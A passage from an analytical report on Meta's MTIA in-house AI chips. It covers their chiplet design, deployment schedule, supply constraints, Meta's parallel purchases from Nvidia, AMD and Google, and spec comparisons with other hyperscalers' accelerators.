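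Separate dies also let Meta use a new manufacturing process only where it helps most. On the MTIA 300, the compute die uses a 3-nanometre process and the input-output die a 5-nanometre one. Smaller transistors let more multipliers fit on a compute die, but they help less with the circuits that drive signals over cables, because those circuits need a certain size and voltage. Engineers can keep a tested input-output design on the older, cheaper process while moving the compute die to a newer one.

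The MTIA 400, 450 and 500 share a chassis, rack and network, so Meta can install each new chip in the same physical space without designing and testing a new rack, cooling system and set of cables every six months. The MTIA 300 uses smaller groups of 16 chips and does not share this design.

The MTIA 400 and 500 use the same rack, but the 72 modules in a full rack can draw 42% more power if they are MTIA 500s. A building with 10 megawatts for accelerator modules could run 115 full racks of MTIA 400s but only 81 of MTIA 500s. Meta would have to build the racks for the higher load from the start or upgrade them later.

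Keeping the network unchanged also leaves the MTIA 500 with less bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed. It has 40 GB/s of scale-up bandwidth for each PFLOPS of MX4 arithmetic, compared with 100 GB/s for the MTIA 400. Models that exchange a lot of data between chips will therefore gain less from the MTIA 500 than its arithmetic speed suggests. ServeTheHome's account of the Hot Chips talk hinted that Meta may enlarge the MTIA 500's scale-up domain beyond 72 chips, which would require changing the network.

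TechInsights' *Server Architecture Trends* (2026) describes the plan as a bet on modular chiplets, disciplined growth in power use and stable workloads. The bet on stable workloads seems to conflict with Meta's argument that workloads change too quickly for a two-year design cycle. Both can be true if the changes mainly affect number formats, memory and particular operations, since Meta can handle those inside the package. A new type of model that needed much more communication between chips would be harder to accommodate.

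Shared parts also create a shared risk. An error in a network chiplet or a rack could hold up three generations at once.

### Four milestones

News reports use "production" and "deployment" loosely, and the schedule is easier to follow with the stages separated.

1. *Tape-out.* The designers finish the chip and send the design to the manufacturer, which makes the masks that print its circuits.
2. *Lab testing.* The first chips arrive, usually several months later. Engineers check that they work, measure their speed and look for faults. A serious fault can require new masks and another wait of several months.
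3. *Volume manufacturing.* The factory starts making the chip in large numbers, and a packaging plant joins the dies to the memory.
4. *Mass deployment.* Meta installs the chips in its data centres and moves live work onto them.

When Meta described the MTIA 300 as "in production" in March, it meant the fourth stage, service, since the chip was already training recommendation models. The July report that the MTIA 400 would go "into production" in September referred to the third stage, manufacturing. The March and September dates mark different milestones, so they are not two releases six months apart.

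### Where each chip stands

The table compares the March plan with the most recent reports.

| Chip | Meta's position in March 2026 | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | In use for recommendation training | Still the only one of the four confirmed in live use |
| MTIA 400 (Iris) | Lab tests finished, deployment to follow | July: manufacturing planned from September |
| MTIA 450 (Arke) | Mass deployment in early 2027 | September: first chips in testing, deployment to begin in the first half of 2027 |
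| MTIA 500 (Astrid) | Mass deployment in 2027, six months after the MTIA 450 | September: design about a month from completion, deployment at the end of 2027 |

Reuters learned about Iris from an internal Meta memo. It reported that testing took only six weeks and found no major problems, which it saw as a sign of momentum in a programme that had floundered for years. Reuters presented the end of testing as news, but Meta had announced in March that it had finished testing the chip in its labs, so the memo may have referred to a later round.

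Manufacturing may have begun in September, but this is unconfirmed. Even if it did, the first large deliveries would probably have come around the end of 2026, because wafers and packages take months to make. Iris would then reach data centres in large numbers only a few months before Arke, or even in the same half-year.

The September news about the other two chips came from a Bloomberg interview with Song. Gestión's *Meta alista su propio chip de IA, así será “Astrid”* (2026), a Peruvian version of the Bloomberg story, describes a plan to begin deploying Arke in the first half of 2027. In March, Meta had planned mass deployment for early 2027. The difference could be a delay of a few months or just looser wording.

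Astrid's date has moved more clearly. Six months after an early-2027 release would have been around the middle of that year. *Meta:明年上半年將部署AI晶片Arke*, from the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報財經新聞, puts Astrid's arrival in data centres at the end of 2027, as does *Meta计划明年上半年部署新款自研AI芯片* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet Jiemian. That still fits the 2027 date in Meta's March post, but a further delay of more than a few weeks would push the chip into 2028. Meta expects to deploy Astrid on a larger scale than Arke.

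### Has Meta reached six months?

As of early December 2026, no public record shows two of these chips entering service six months apart. Meta (2024) presented the previous chip, the MTIA 200, in April 2024, when it was already helping to run advertising models. The MTIA 300 entered service almost two years later.

Comparing the chips at the same stage gives a better idea of the pace. The entries marked "estimate" are inferred from other dates.

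| Milestone | MTIA 300 | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chips in the lab | 2025 or earlier (estimate) | By early 2026 (estimate) | 1 September 2026 | Early 2027 (estimate) |
| Live use in data centres | Early 2026 | End of 2026 or early 2027 (estimate) | First half of 2027 (plan) | End of 2027 (plan) |

If the six-week test in the memo was the one Meta completed before its March announcement, the first MTIA 400s arrived by late January, at least seven months before the first MTIA 450s. The MTIA 500 could follow the 450 by five or six months, so Meta may be designing chips at close to the promised pace, even though it is deploying them more slowly.

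The MTIA 300 entered service in early 2026, and the MTIA 500 is planned for the end of 2027, about 22 months later. Three new chips in that time would arrive an average of just over seven months apart. The March schedule implied about 18 months in total, or six per chip. Seven months would still be much faster than the industry's usual one to two years, but that pace depends on three deployments Meta has yet to confirm.

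Arke's date looks achievable based on Meta's record. The MTIA 200 went from first silicon to live use in less than nine months, and the same pace from 1 September 2026 would put Arke in use by 1 June 2027, a month before the half-year ends. Arke is a far more complicated chip, with several dies, HBM and a 72-chip network, but the MTIA 400 gives Meta a chance to solve the rack and network problems first. A fault that needed new masks would probably push Arke into the second half of the year.

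### Memory, packaging and factory capacity

Finishing a chip's design does not guarantee that Meta can get enough memory to build it in volume. Each MTIA 400 needs eight stacks of HBM, so 100,000 chips would need 800,000 stacks. A 36 GB stack normally contains twelve memory dies, which makes 9.6 million dies in all. The MTIA 200 used LPDDR instead of HBM, so Meta's existing hundreds of thousands of inference chips are little evidence that it can get HBM in similar numbers.

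Memory was already scarce when Meta planned to start making Iris. In July, Reuters reported that the shortage had led companies such as Apple to raise prices, and Morgan Stanley analysts considered rising chip prices a concern for the whole economy. According to the memo, Meta had signed multi-year supply agreements with Samsung for memory, Sandisk for flash storage and Sumitomo Electric for fibre-optic equipment. It is unclear whether the Samsung agreement covers HBM for MTIA chips.

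Long memory contracts reduce the risk of a shortage but are hard to combine with frequent redesigns. The MTIA 400 uses HBM3E, while the MTIA 450 probably needs HBM4. Meta has to estimate how much of each it will need before it finishes testing the newer chip. If Arke arrives late, Meta may have too much HBM4 and too little HBM3E to build more MTIA 400s in the meantime.

Advanced packaging, which joins the dies and memory stacks with very fine wiring, is another possible bottleneck. Using chiplets speeds up design but makes assembly harder, because each added part can fail. An MTIA 400 has five chiplets and eight memory stacks. If each of these 13 parts had a 99% chance of surviving assembly (an illustrative figure), about 88% of packages would work. For the MTIA 500, which has seven chiplets, about 86% would work with eight memory stacks and about 79% with sixteen. A failure at this stage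 can waste good compute dies and expensive memory.

TSMC also makes chips for Nvidia and AMD, so Meta's GPU orders compete with MTIA for TSMC's capacity. Meta has not disclosed how much capacity it has reserved for its own chips. Moving quickly to new processes, including the 2-nanometre one planned for a later MTIA chip, means seeking capacity that is likely to be in high demand among other customers.

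### Testing and supporting many generations

Twelve Arke chips were enough for Meta to run real models, but they are a small sample. If a fault affected 1% of chips, a batch of twelve would have only an 11% chance of including a faulty one. If it affected 0.1%, the chance would be about 1%. Meta found serious problems in the MTIA 200 only when it tested or ran large numbers of servers.

Twelve chips also cannot fill a 72-chip rack. If Arke uses the MTIA 400's trays, twelve chips would fill three of the rack's eighteen trays. Meta can study the network with MTIA 400s, but it still has to test how Arke behaves when all 72 chips communicate and draw power together.

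Each generation needs software and maintenance for years after its release. By the end of 2027, Meta plans to have the MTIA 300, 400, 450 and 500 in service, probably alongside many MTIA 200s. If each of these five generations needed 23 firmware updates a year, as the MTIA 200 did in 2024, Meta would have to release 115 a year, or more than two a week. The generations could share some of that work. Engineers would also have to tune kernels for each chip and keep spare parts.

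New hardware takes engineers' time even when another company designs it. According to the July memo, adopting the latest GPUs "has been a heavy lift, and it has cost us time." With MTIA, Meta has to find faults in the chip as well as adapt its software.

Short intervals also make it harder to recover the cost of a design. Suppose one generation cost $1 billion to develop and each chip saved Meta $5,000 compared with a GPU. Meta would need to use 200,000 chips to break even. It could keep making an older chip after its successor appeared, but it would give up some of the benefit of the new one. Meta says modular designs limit the development cost and the chips' benefits can offset it, but it has not published figures for either.

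### The training chip Meta reportedly dropped

None of the four chips is designed primarily to train large generative models. Meta had reportedly been working on one that was, called Olympus, but The Information reported in February 2026 that Meta had scrapped it. Tech Brew mentions several development roadblocks, and Griffin and Ludlow add that Meta moved to a less complicated version.

Meta neither confirmed nor denied this, but a spokesperson said the company regularly evaluates and changes its chip plans and learns from the products it deploys. On 4 March, finance chief Susan Li told a Morgan Stanley conference that Meta still intended to develop processors for training future AI models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Develop Custom Chips to Train Its AI Models* (2026). She said Meta had started with recommendation and had deployed its own chips on the largest scale there.

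If the report about Olympus is right, Meta has abandoned at least two chip plans in about four years, counting the inference chip whose rollout it cancelled in 2022. With the MTIA 300, Meta has shown it can build a training chip for recommendation models, which need less arithmetic and more memory and communication than large generative models. Song has given training chips for generative models a lower priority for now. "We see inference demand exploding at the moment," Song said in an interview, according to a news report archived by LexisNexis.

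Meta's March post describes the four new chips as groundwork for later generative AI training, and the MTIA 400 already supports an 8-bit format intended for training. Meta has not named the simpler chip that reportedly replaced Olympus or given a date for it. If its design began in early 2026 and took the usual two years, it would reach production in 2028, after the last of the four announced chips.

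## Why Meta still buys chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google

Meta has no chip of its own for training large generative models, and it did not plan to start manufacturing its first MTIA chip for serving them until September 2026. It also wants to roughly double its computing capacity in 2027. Meta therefore signed large agreements with Nvidia and AMD in February 2026, weeks before it announced the four MTIA chips, and by October it was also using Google's AI chips.

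| Date (2026) | Supplier | Chips | Announced quantity | Known firm commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | Nvidia | Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, Grace and Vera CPUs | "Millions" of GPUs | Multi-year agreement, value undisclosed |
| 24 February | AMD | Instinct GPUs of several generations | Up to 6 gigawatts | The first gigawatt |
| Reported 22 October | Google | Tensor processing units (TPUs) | None given | Unknown |

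### Nvidia: millions of GPUs at an undisclosed price

Nvidia and Meta announced a multi-year partnership to deploy "millions of NVIDIA Blackwell and Rubin GPUs", according to TechInformed. Blackwell was Nvidia's current generation at the time, and Rubin was the next. Nvidia did not disclose the deal's value (Reuters, *Nvidia to sell Meta millions of chips in multiyear deal*, 2026).

"Millions" of GPUs means at least two million. Assuming each GPU needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, two million would need 4 gigawatts. The Nvidia order is therefore probably several times as large as Meta's first commitment to MTIA chips under its April agreement with Broadcom, which is for more than 1 gigawatt.

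Part of the deal covers hardware that doesn't compete with MTIA. Meta is also buying Nvidia's Spectrum-X networking equipment and Grace CPUs, with some of the CPUs going into servers without GPUs. Accelerators cannot replace CPUs, and each MTIA 300 needs its own host CPU. The companies were less definite about Vera, Grace's successor, and mentioned only the "potential for large-scale deployment in 2027".

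Meta would have needed most of the GPUs it agreed to buy from Nvidia even if MTIA had gone exactly to plan, because the MTIA 450 and 500 will not arrive until 2027 and Meta designed neither mainly for training. SiliconANGLE's *Meta agrees to buy millions more AI chips from Nvidia* (2026) presents the deal as a reason to doubt Meta's in-house hardware, but the size of the order is weak evidence for that.

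### AMD: one firm gigawatt and a warrant

AMD (2026) announced an agreement to supply Meta with up to 6 gigawatts of its Instinct GPUs over several generations. Meta had committed to buy only the first gigawatt, according to AMD's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator.

For that first gigawatt, AMD is adapting its MI450 design into a custom GPU optimised for Meta's workloads. AMD scheduled the first shipments for the second half of 2026, in a rack called Helios that it developed with Meta. Meta already had many of AMD's older MI300 and MI350 GPUs. Zuckerberg said the new agreement would provide "efficient inference compute" and help Meta diversify, which suggests Meta wants the chips mainly for running models.

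AMD also gave Meta a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. Meta can buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each until 23 February 2031. That is about 10% of AMD, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Velazquez (2026), in *Meta and AMD Announce New AI Infrastructure Deal Worth Billions*, cites. Meta has to meet three kinds of condition to get the shares:

1. *Purchases.* The first block of shares vests, or becomes available, when AMD has shipped the first gigawatt. The last vests only if Meta buys all six.
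2. *AMD's share price.* Each block has a minimum price, which rises to $600 for the last one.
3. *Other milestones.* Meta must also meet certain technical and commercial conditions before it can use the shares that have vested.

If AMD's share price reached $600, Meta could buy all 160 million shares for $1.6 million, and they would be worth $96 billion. The whole chip agreement could be worth up to $100 billion, according to Fortune (2026), so Meta could recover nearly the full price of the GPUs. This would come at the expense of AMD's other shareholders, whose stakes would shrink. If the price stayed well below $600, Meta would get fewer shares, or none.

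The warrant gives Meta a reason to keep buying from AMD after the first gigawatt, even where an MTIA chip could do the work. If AMD divided the shares equally, each gigawatt would bring Meta 26.7 million shares. At $200 a share, they would be worth $5.3 billion, about a third of the roughly $16.7 billion cost of a gigawatt of GPUs, based on Fortune's figure. An MTIA system priced 20% below AMD's would then be more expensive than AMD's once the value of the shares was subtracted. AMD may have divided the shares differently, but any valuable block means MTIA has to be cheaper by a larger margin.

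Meta can also meet its purchase targets through authorised third parties, such as a company that runs the GPUs on its behalf. So some of the 6 gigawatts may never be installed in Meta's own data centres.

### A cheaper AMD chip for recommendation

In July, *Meta to use custom AMD Instinct MI400 accelerators with 144GB of HBM4* (Shilov, 2026) described a report that Meta would use a version of AMD's MI400-series GPU with a third of the usual memory. The chip is for selected workloads, mainly recommendation systems. Removing memory could greatly reduce its cost but would make it less versatile. The MI450 belongs to the same series, so this may be the custom GPU in the February agreement or a second variant of it.

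With a third of the usual memory, each AMD chip would have 144 GB of HBM. The 288 GB left out is as much as an MTIA 450 has. HBM is scarce and expensive, so the saving could be large.

The choice is surprising for recommendation training, because Meta put 216 GB of memory on the MTIA 300 partly so that it could train with fewer chips. The parameters of a 600 GB model would fit on three MTIA 300s but need five of the AMD chips. The AMD chip's 144 GB makes more sense for inference. It is slightly more than the MTIA 200's maximum of 128 GB, and newer recommendation models need more arithmetic, which favours a fast GPU.

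If the report is right, AMD's chip would compete with MTIA for the work Meta knows best. It would also weaken the argument that Meta needs its own chips to avoid paying for features it doesn't use, because a customer that buys gigawatts of GPUs can apparently have some unneeded features removed. Meta would still pay AMD's profit margin, but it would avoid much of the cost and risk of developing another chip.

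### Google's TPUs

Google designs TPUs for its own AI work and has long rented them out through its cloud service. Meta now also uses them to serve AI models in production, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. The headline describes the chips as sold to an outside customer and located in Meta's own buildings. The article draws on a software post on Google's developer blog, and it is unclear how many TPUs Meta has or what it pays for them.

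Software helps explain why Meta could adopt Google's TPUs. SGLang, an inference engine similar to vLLM, previously needed Google's JAX framework to run on TPUs. A new version works directly with PyTorch, so most models need no rewriting. PyTorch's portability helps Meta move models from GPUs to MTIA, but it also makes it easier to move them to a competitor's chip, so MTIA has to be cheaper or faster for each workload.

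### From 7 to 14 gigawatts

Meta expects to have about 7 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2026 and 14 in 2027, according to a Reuters report of 9 July on an internal memo. Meta declined to comment on the specifics (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September*). When an analyst on Meta's July results call asked about the doubling, Li did not confirm a number but said current plans aimed to maximise capacity in both years.

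| Agreement | Gigawatts | Share of 14 GW | Share of the 7 GW to be added in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA, initial commitment | more than 1 | about 7% | about 14% |
| AMD, binding part | 1 | 7% | 14% |
| AMD, maximum | 6 | 43% | 86% |

The shares are rough because Meta's total probably includes CPUs, older servers and perhaps cooling, while the agreements may count only the new AI systems. The dates also differ. AMD's 6 gigawatts cover several generations of GPUs and will probably take until well after 2027, and some of the MTIA chips may also arrive later.

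One gigawatt would still be a huge increase for MTIA. Meta's existing fleet has hundreds of thousands of chips, but an MTIA 200 has a thermal design power of only 85 watts, so even 900,000 of them would draw about 77 megawatts, or 1% of 7 gigawatts, not counting the rest of their servers. If 70% of a gigawatt went to accelerator modules, it could power about 580,000 MTIA 400s or 410,000 MTIA 500s, each far more powerful than an MTIA 200.

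The other 13 gigawatts have to come from elsewhere. *Meta readies Iris chip, locks in supply for push to 14 gigawatts* (Wang, 2026) links Meta's long-term supply contracts to the expansion. The contracts do not show how Meta will divide its capacity between MTIA and GPU systems, because both need the same kinds of components.

### Capital spending

Meta expects capital expenditure of $135–145 billion in 2026, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026), which covers the third-quarter results of 21 October. The midpoint, $140 billion, is almost double what Meta spent in 2025. Meta has raised the bottom of the range twice since April, from $125 billion to $130 billion and then to $135 billion, but has kept the top at $145 billion.

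Meta spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier. The total for the first nine months was just over $85 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). To meet its forecast, Meta has to spend roughly $50–60 billion in the fourth quarter, about 40–70% more than in the third. Such an increase would fit the delivery of a lot of new hardware, but Meta has not said how much of the spending is for chips.

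The spending is already straining Meta's finances. Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, was negative $2.1 billion in the third quarter. Meta plans to issue a new class of non-voting shares, which would let it raise more money for AI.

Capital spending is a poor measure of how many chips Meta buys, because it also covers buildings and networks and rises when components get more expensive. Belcourt, a machine-written review of Meta's first-quarter results, attributes April's increase in the capital spending forecast mainly to component prices. It also lists a $107 billion rise in contractual commitments, partly for multi-year cloud deals. Renting from cloud companies gives Meta more computing capacity, but the fees generally count as operating costs rather than capital spending.

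Li gave no forecast for 2027 in July. At $16.7 billion per gigawatt, the rate implied by Fortune's figure for AMD, accelerators for another 7 gigawatts would cost about $117 billion, excluding the buildings. Meta would then have to spend much more than in 2026, rent more capacity or share the cost with partners. It has already started sharing costs through a venture with the investment company BlackRock, announced in July, to develop a 1-gigawatt data centre in El Paso, Texas.

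### Which chips do which work

Meta doesn't publish a breakdown of its workloads by chip. The table combines what Meta and its suppliers have disclosed with inferences from each chip's design.

| Work | Chips in use | Planned or reported additions |
|---|---|---|
| Training the largest generative models | GPUs, mainly Nvidia's | An MTIA training chip, with no date |
| Serving generative models | Nvidia and AMD GPUs, Google TPUs | MTIA 400, 450 and 500; AMD's custom GPU |
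| Training recommendation models | GPUs, including for GEM; MTIA 300 | More MTIA chips |
| Running recommendation models | MTIA 200; Nvidia and AMD GPUs | AMD's 144 GB chip |

The first row is the main reason Meta cannot stop buying GPUs. In October, Meta (2026) described Muse Wonder as its first frontier model, one intended to compete with the best available. None of the MTIA chips in service was designed to train such a model, so Meta almost certainly used other companies' chips. Zuckerberg said in July that a substantial amount of Meta's computing capacity goes to training models for its AI lab. If that were a third of 14 gigawatts, about 4.7 gigawatts would go to work that none of the four announced MTIA chips is mainly designed to do.

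MTIA could replace the most GPUs in serving generative models. Meta's assistants, business agents and coding tools all need inference, and their use is growing, but for now Meta has to meet that demand with chips it can get in volume. The MTIA 450 and 500 will also have to compete with GPUs that Meta bought for training, which can run inference once newer GPUs replace them.

MTIA is best established in recommendation, but even there, Meta's Andromeda retrieval engine also runs on Nvidia and AMD hardware.

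### Less dependence on Nvidia, or more capacity?

Griffin and Ludlow reported in March that Meta's stated aims for MTIA include relying less on outside chipmakers, diversifying its hardware and cutting costs. But The News International's *Meta to double AI compute to 14 gigawatts by 2027* (2026) describes the MTIA 400, or Iris, as a supplement to the Nvidia and AMD chips Meta buys, not a replacement for them.

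Both descriptions can be true, because dependence can mean a share or an amount. If Nvidia hardware made up 6 of Meta's 7 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and 10 of its 14 in 2027, Nvidia's share would fall from 86% to 71%, while the amount of Nvidia hardware would grow by two-thirds.

The strongest evidence that Meta's chips replace GPUs comes from recommendation inference. Meta moved live models from GPUs to the MTIA 200 and reported that this cut costs by an average of 44%, so at least some MTIA 200s did work that GPUs would otherwise have done. The MTIA 300 may now be taking over work from GPUs in recommendation training.

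For generative models, MTIA is better described as extra capacity than as a replacement for GPUs, at least until the end of 2027. Zuckerberg said in July that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand", and that other companies were offering to rent Meta's capacity for much more than it had cost. Meta therefore has little reason to cancel a GPU order when an MTIA rack arrives, since it can use both or rent one out. However, MTIA adds less if it takes TSMC capacity or memory that would otherwise have gone into GPUs for Meta.

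Bargaining power is harder to measure because MTIA could provide it without running much of Meta's work. If Meta spent $50 billion on GPUs and used a credible threat to switch to its own chips to win a 5% discount, it would save $2.5 billion. Li told investors in July that custom silicon would provide "long-term strategic flexibility and supply chain leverage", according to Meta's transcript. She was discussing capacity for 2028 and beyond. Meta is preparing the buildings and networks for that capacity now but will choose the servers later. When it negotiates with suppliers for those servers, it may have four generations of its own chips in service.

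MTIA may have had little to do with the AMD warrant, even though the warrant looks like evidence that Meta already has this kind of power. In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant for the same number of shares in return for the same 6 gigawatts, although OpenAI had no chip of its own in service, so the promise of a very large order was apparently enough. AMD could also reduce Meta's dependence on Nvidia more than MTIA does, because its agreement with Meta allows for up to 6 gigawatts, compared with an initial 1 gigawatt for MTIA.

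Meta could largely settle whether MTIA is taking over work that Nvidia's chips now do by publishing its capacity by supplier for each year, separately for training, generative inference and recommendation. If MTIA's share of generative inference rose and Nvidia's fell, MTIA would be taking over some of that work. The share of tokens produced or advertisements scored on each type of chip would be a better measure than gigawatts or chip counts.

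Meta's annual payments to Nvidia would show whether the total bill was falling, but judging its reliance on Nvidia would also require comparing those payments with the growth in its computing needs. If capacity doubled and payments rose by only 50%, Meta would be relying less on Nvidia for each unit of computing, though the reason might be chips from AMD or Google rather than MTIA. Measuring MTIA's effect would require knowing which GPU orders Meta reduced because it had an MTIA chip available. Comparing the price Meta pays per GPU with the price paid by a buyer of similar size that has no chip of its own would help show whether MTIA gives Meta bargaining power.

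## How MTIA compares with other companies' chips

Google, Amazon and Microsoft also design chips to run AI models in their own data centres. Google started more than a decade ago with its TPUs, which it first used for jobs such as voice recognition and translation. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has offered an inference chip called Inferentia since 2019, and its Trainium chips handle both training and inference. Microsoft designs the Maia chips, and by January 2026 it had installed the second, Maia 200, in a data centre near Des Moines, Iowa.

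### Why they all build inference chips

Nvidia's gross margin, recently more than 70%, is a large part of the reason hyperscalers design their own chips. At a margin of 75%, a GPU that costs $10,000 to make sells for $40,000. A hyperscaler with its own chip usually pays a smaller margin to a partner such as Broadcom, but it also pays for the design. A $1 billion design cost spread over 500,000 chips would add $2,000 to the cost of each.

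The saving depends on keeping the chips busy. People use search engines, office software and social media every day, so these companies can forecast much of their demand for inference. They can fill their own chips first and use GPUs for the rest. Microsoft plans to make Maia the main inference system for its own products from 2027, with several gigawatts of capacity, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026).

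Companies that design their own chips also know which models they will run. According to Vahdat in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Google sized the on-chip memory in its newest inference chip for the key-value caches of reasoning models in production. Inference is more predictable than training. *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) explains that researchers training models try many designs and need software that supports a wide range of operations, while the models in service change more slowly. Trainium therefore worked well for inference before it suited research training.

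Tom's Hardware's *Meta's new MTIA lineup joins hyperscalers' unified push for dedicated inferencing chips* describes custom chips taking over predictable inference while GPUs continue to handle training. This fits Meta better than Google, which trains its Gemini models on TPUs. But these companies all still buy from Nvidia. AWS plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over two years, according to *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026).

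### The chips side by side

The table gives dense peak speeds, which exclude the extra speed some chips gain by skipping part of a layer's parameters. Meta's four-bit figures are for MX4, and Nvidia's are for NVFP4, a slightly different format. Dashes mark missing figures.

The Maia 200 figures come from Microsoft's *Maia 200*, and the TPU 8i figures come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). The TPU 8i Max combines two TPU 8i chips in one package, and Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists it with double the compute and bandwidth. The Trainium4 entries are calculated from Trainium3's figures, because Amazon has described the newer chip as having ten times the computing performance, five times the memory bandwidth and twice the memory capacity of Trainium3 (EconoTimes, *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027*, 2026). The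 Maia 300's memory and power figures come from *Microsoft Maia 300* (Schilling, 2026). The Nvidia and AMD rows use the companies' published ratings.

| Chip | Release | HBM (GB) | HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | 4-bit (PFLOPS) | 8-bit (PFLOPS) | Power (W) | Scale-up domain (chips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 288 | 8 | 15 | 5 | 1,400 | 72 |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 288 | 8 | 10.1 | 5 | 1,400 | 8 |
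| Google Ironwood | Late 2025 | 192 | 7.4 | – | 4.6 | – | 9,216 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | December 2025 | 144 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 | – | 144 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | January 2026 | 216 | 7 | over 10 | over 5 | 750 | 6,144 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Second half of 2026 (plan) | 288 | 22 | 50 | 17.5 | – | 72 |
| AMD MI455X | Second half of 2026 (plan) | 432 | 19.6 | 40 | 20 | – | 72 |
| Google TPU 8i | "Coming soon" in November 2026 | 288 | 8.6 | 10.1 | – | – | 1,152 |
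| Google TPU 8i Max | "Coming soon" in November 2026 | – | 17.2 | 20.2 | – | – | – |
| Microsoft Maia 300 | 2027 (plan) | 288 | – | – | – | 1,000 | – |
| Amazon Trainium4 | Second half of 2027 (plan) | 288 | 24.5 | about 25, format not stated | – | – | – |
| Meta MTIA 400 | End of 2026 or early 2027 (estimate) | 288 | 9.2 | 12 | 6 | 1,200 | 72 |
| Meta MTIA 450 | First half of 2027 (plan) | 288 | 18.4 | 21 | 7 | 1,400 | 72 |
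| Meta MTIA 500 | End of 2027 (plan) | 384–512 | 27.6 | 30 | 10 | 1,700 | 72 |

Nvidia rates Rubin at 50 PFLOPS for four-bit inference and 35 for four-bit training. The inference figure relies on hardware that compresses data during the calculation, so the training figure may be a fairer comparison with the other chips' peaks.

Google, like Meta, compares different number formats across generations. It advertises nearly three times as much compute per pod (its largest group of linked chips) for the TPU 8t, its new training chip, as for Ironwood, but it measures the TPU 8t in four-bit arithmetic and Ironwood in eight-bit. Gupta and Mugazambi write that the four-bit format doubles the TPU 8t's matrix throughput, so in eight-bit arithmetic each chip should be only about 1.4 times as fast as an Ironwood chip. XPU.pub's *Google TPUv8* points out that Google has not published the newer chips' speed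 in formats other than four-bit.

Google has also been imprecise about dates. In April it said the TPU 8t and 8i would be generally available later in 2026, but in November its website still listed them as coming soon. By then Google had added two more systems built from the same silicon. It says this modular approach lets it deliver specialised systems in months rather than years, and Meta says almost the same about its chiplets (Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*).

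### Testing Meta's two claims

In March 2026, Meta said that the MTIA 400 was competitive with leading commercial products and that the MTIA 450 had much higher memory bandwidth than those products. Blackwell Ultra and the MI355X were the leading GPUs on sale at the time. The percentages below are MTIA's peak figures divided by each GPU's.

| Compared with | MTIA 400 bandwidth | MTIA 400 4-bit speed | MTIA 450 bandwidth | MTIA 450 4-bit speed |
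|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 115% | 80% | 230% | 140% |
| AMD MI355X | 115% | 119% | 230% | 208% |
| Nvidia Rubin | 42% | 24% | 84% | 42% |
| AMD MI455X | 47% | 30% | 94% | 53% |

The claim about the MTIA 400 was fair in March, judging by the chips' specifications. The MTIA 400 has as much memory as either GPU then on sale and 15% more bandwidth. It is also 20% faster at eight-bit arithmetic, and its module power is 200 watts lower. Only Blackwell Ultra is faster at four-bit arithmetic.

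If Rubin and the MI455X arrive on schedule, the MTIA 400 will be competing with them by the time Meta installs it in large numbers. It has less than half their bandwidth and about a quarter to a third of their four-bit speed, so it would be competitive only if it were much cheaper per chip.

The MTIA 400 compares better with other hyperscalers' chips. It has slightly more bandwidth and four-bit speed than Google's TPU 8i. Microsoft's Maia 200 has about three-quarters of the MTIA 400's bandwidth and over 80% of its four-bit speed at 63% of the power, so it may be more efficient. But these figures overstate the difference in power, because Microsoft's 750 watts is for the chip alone and Meta's 1,200 watts is for the whole module.

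The bandwidth claim was also correct in March, when the MTIA 450's planned 18.4 TB/s was 2.3 times that of either GPU. But Meta was comparing a chip due in 2027 with existing products. The MTIA 450 will enter service with slightly less bandwidth than the leading GPUs, Rubin and the MI455X, if all three arrive as planned.

The MTIA 450 still compares much better than the MTIA 400 does, and it may do well per watt. It has 13.1 GB/s of bandwidth per watt of module power, compared with 5.7 for Blackwell Ultra. Rubin would have to draw less than about 1,670 watts to exceed the MTIA 450's ratio.

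The MTIA 500 could lead on bandwidth per package at the end of 2027, unless Nvidia releases Rubin Ultra as planned. The MTIA 500 would have 25% more bandwidth than Rubin and 13% more than the target for Trainium4, but Nvidia announced in 2025 that Rubin Ultra would follow in the second half of 2027 with about 32 TB/s per package.

### What peak figures leave out

Trainium3 is the weakest current chip in the table by most measures, with 61% of Blackwell Ultra's bandwidth and a sixth of its four-bit speed. Yet *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reports that in tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Trainium3 and Google's TPUs matched or beat Nvidia's GB300, a system built on Blackwell Ultra, on the cost of generating tokens.

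Price explains part of that result. Suppose a GPU costs $4 an hour to own and run and generates 10 million tokens in that time, while a custom chip costs $1.50 an hour and generates 5 million. The custom chip is half as fast, but a million tokens cost 30 cents on it and 40 cents on the GPU. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to both Amazon's very low supply costs and the chip's design. Meta has not published what an MTIA chip costs, so the table cannot show whether the MTIA 400 is good value.

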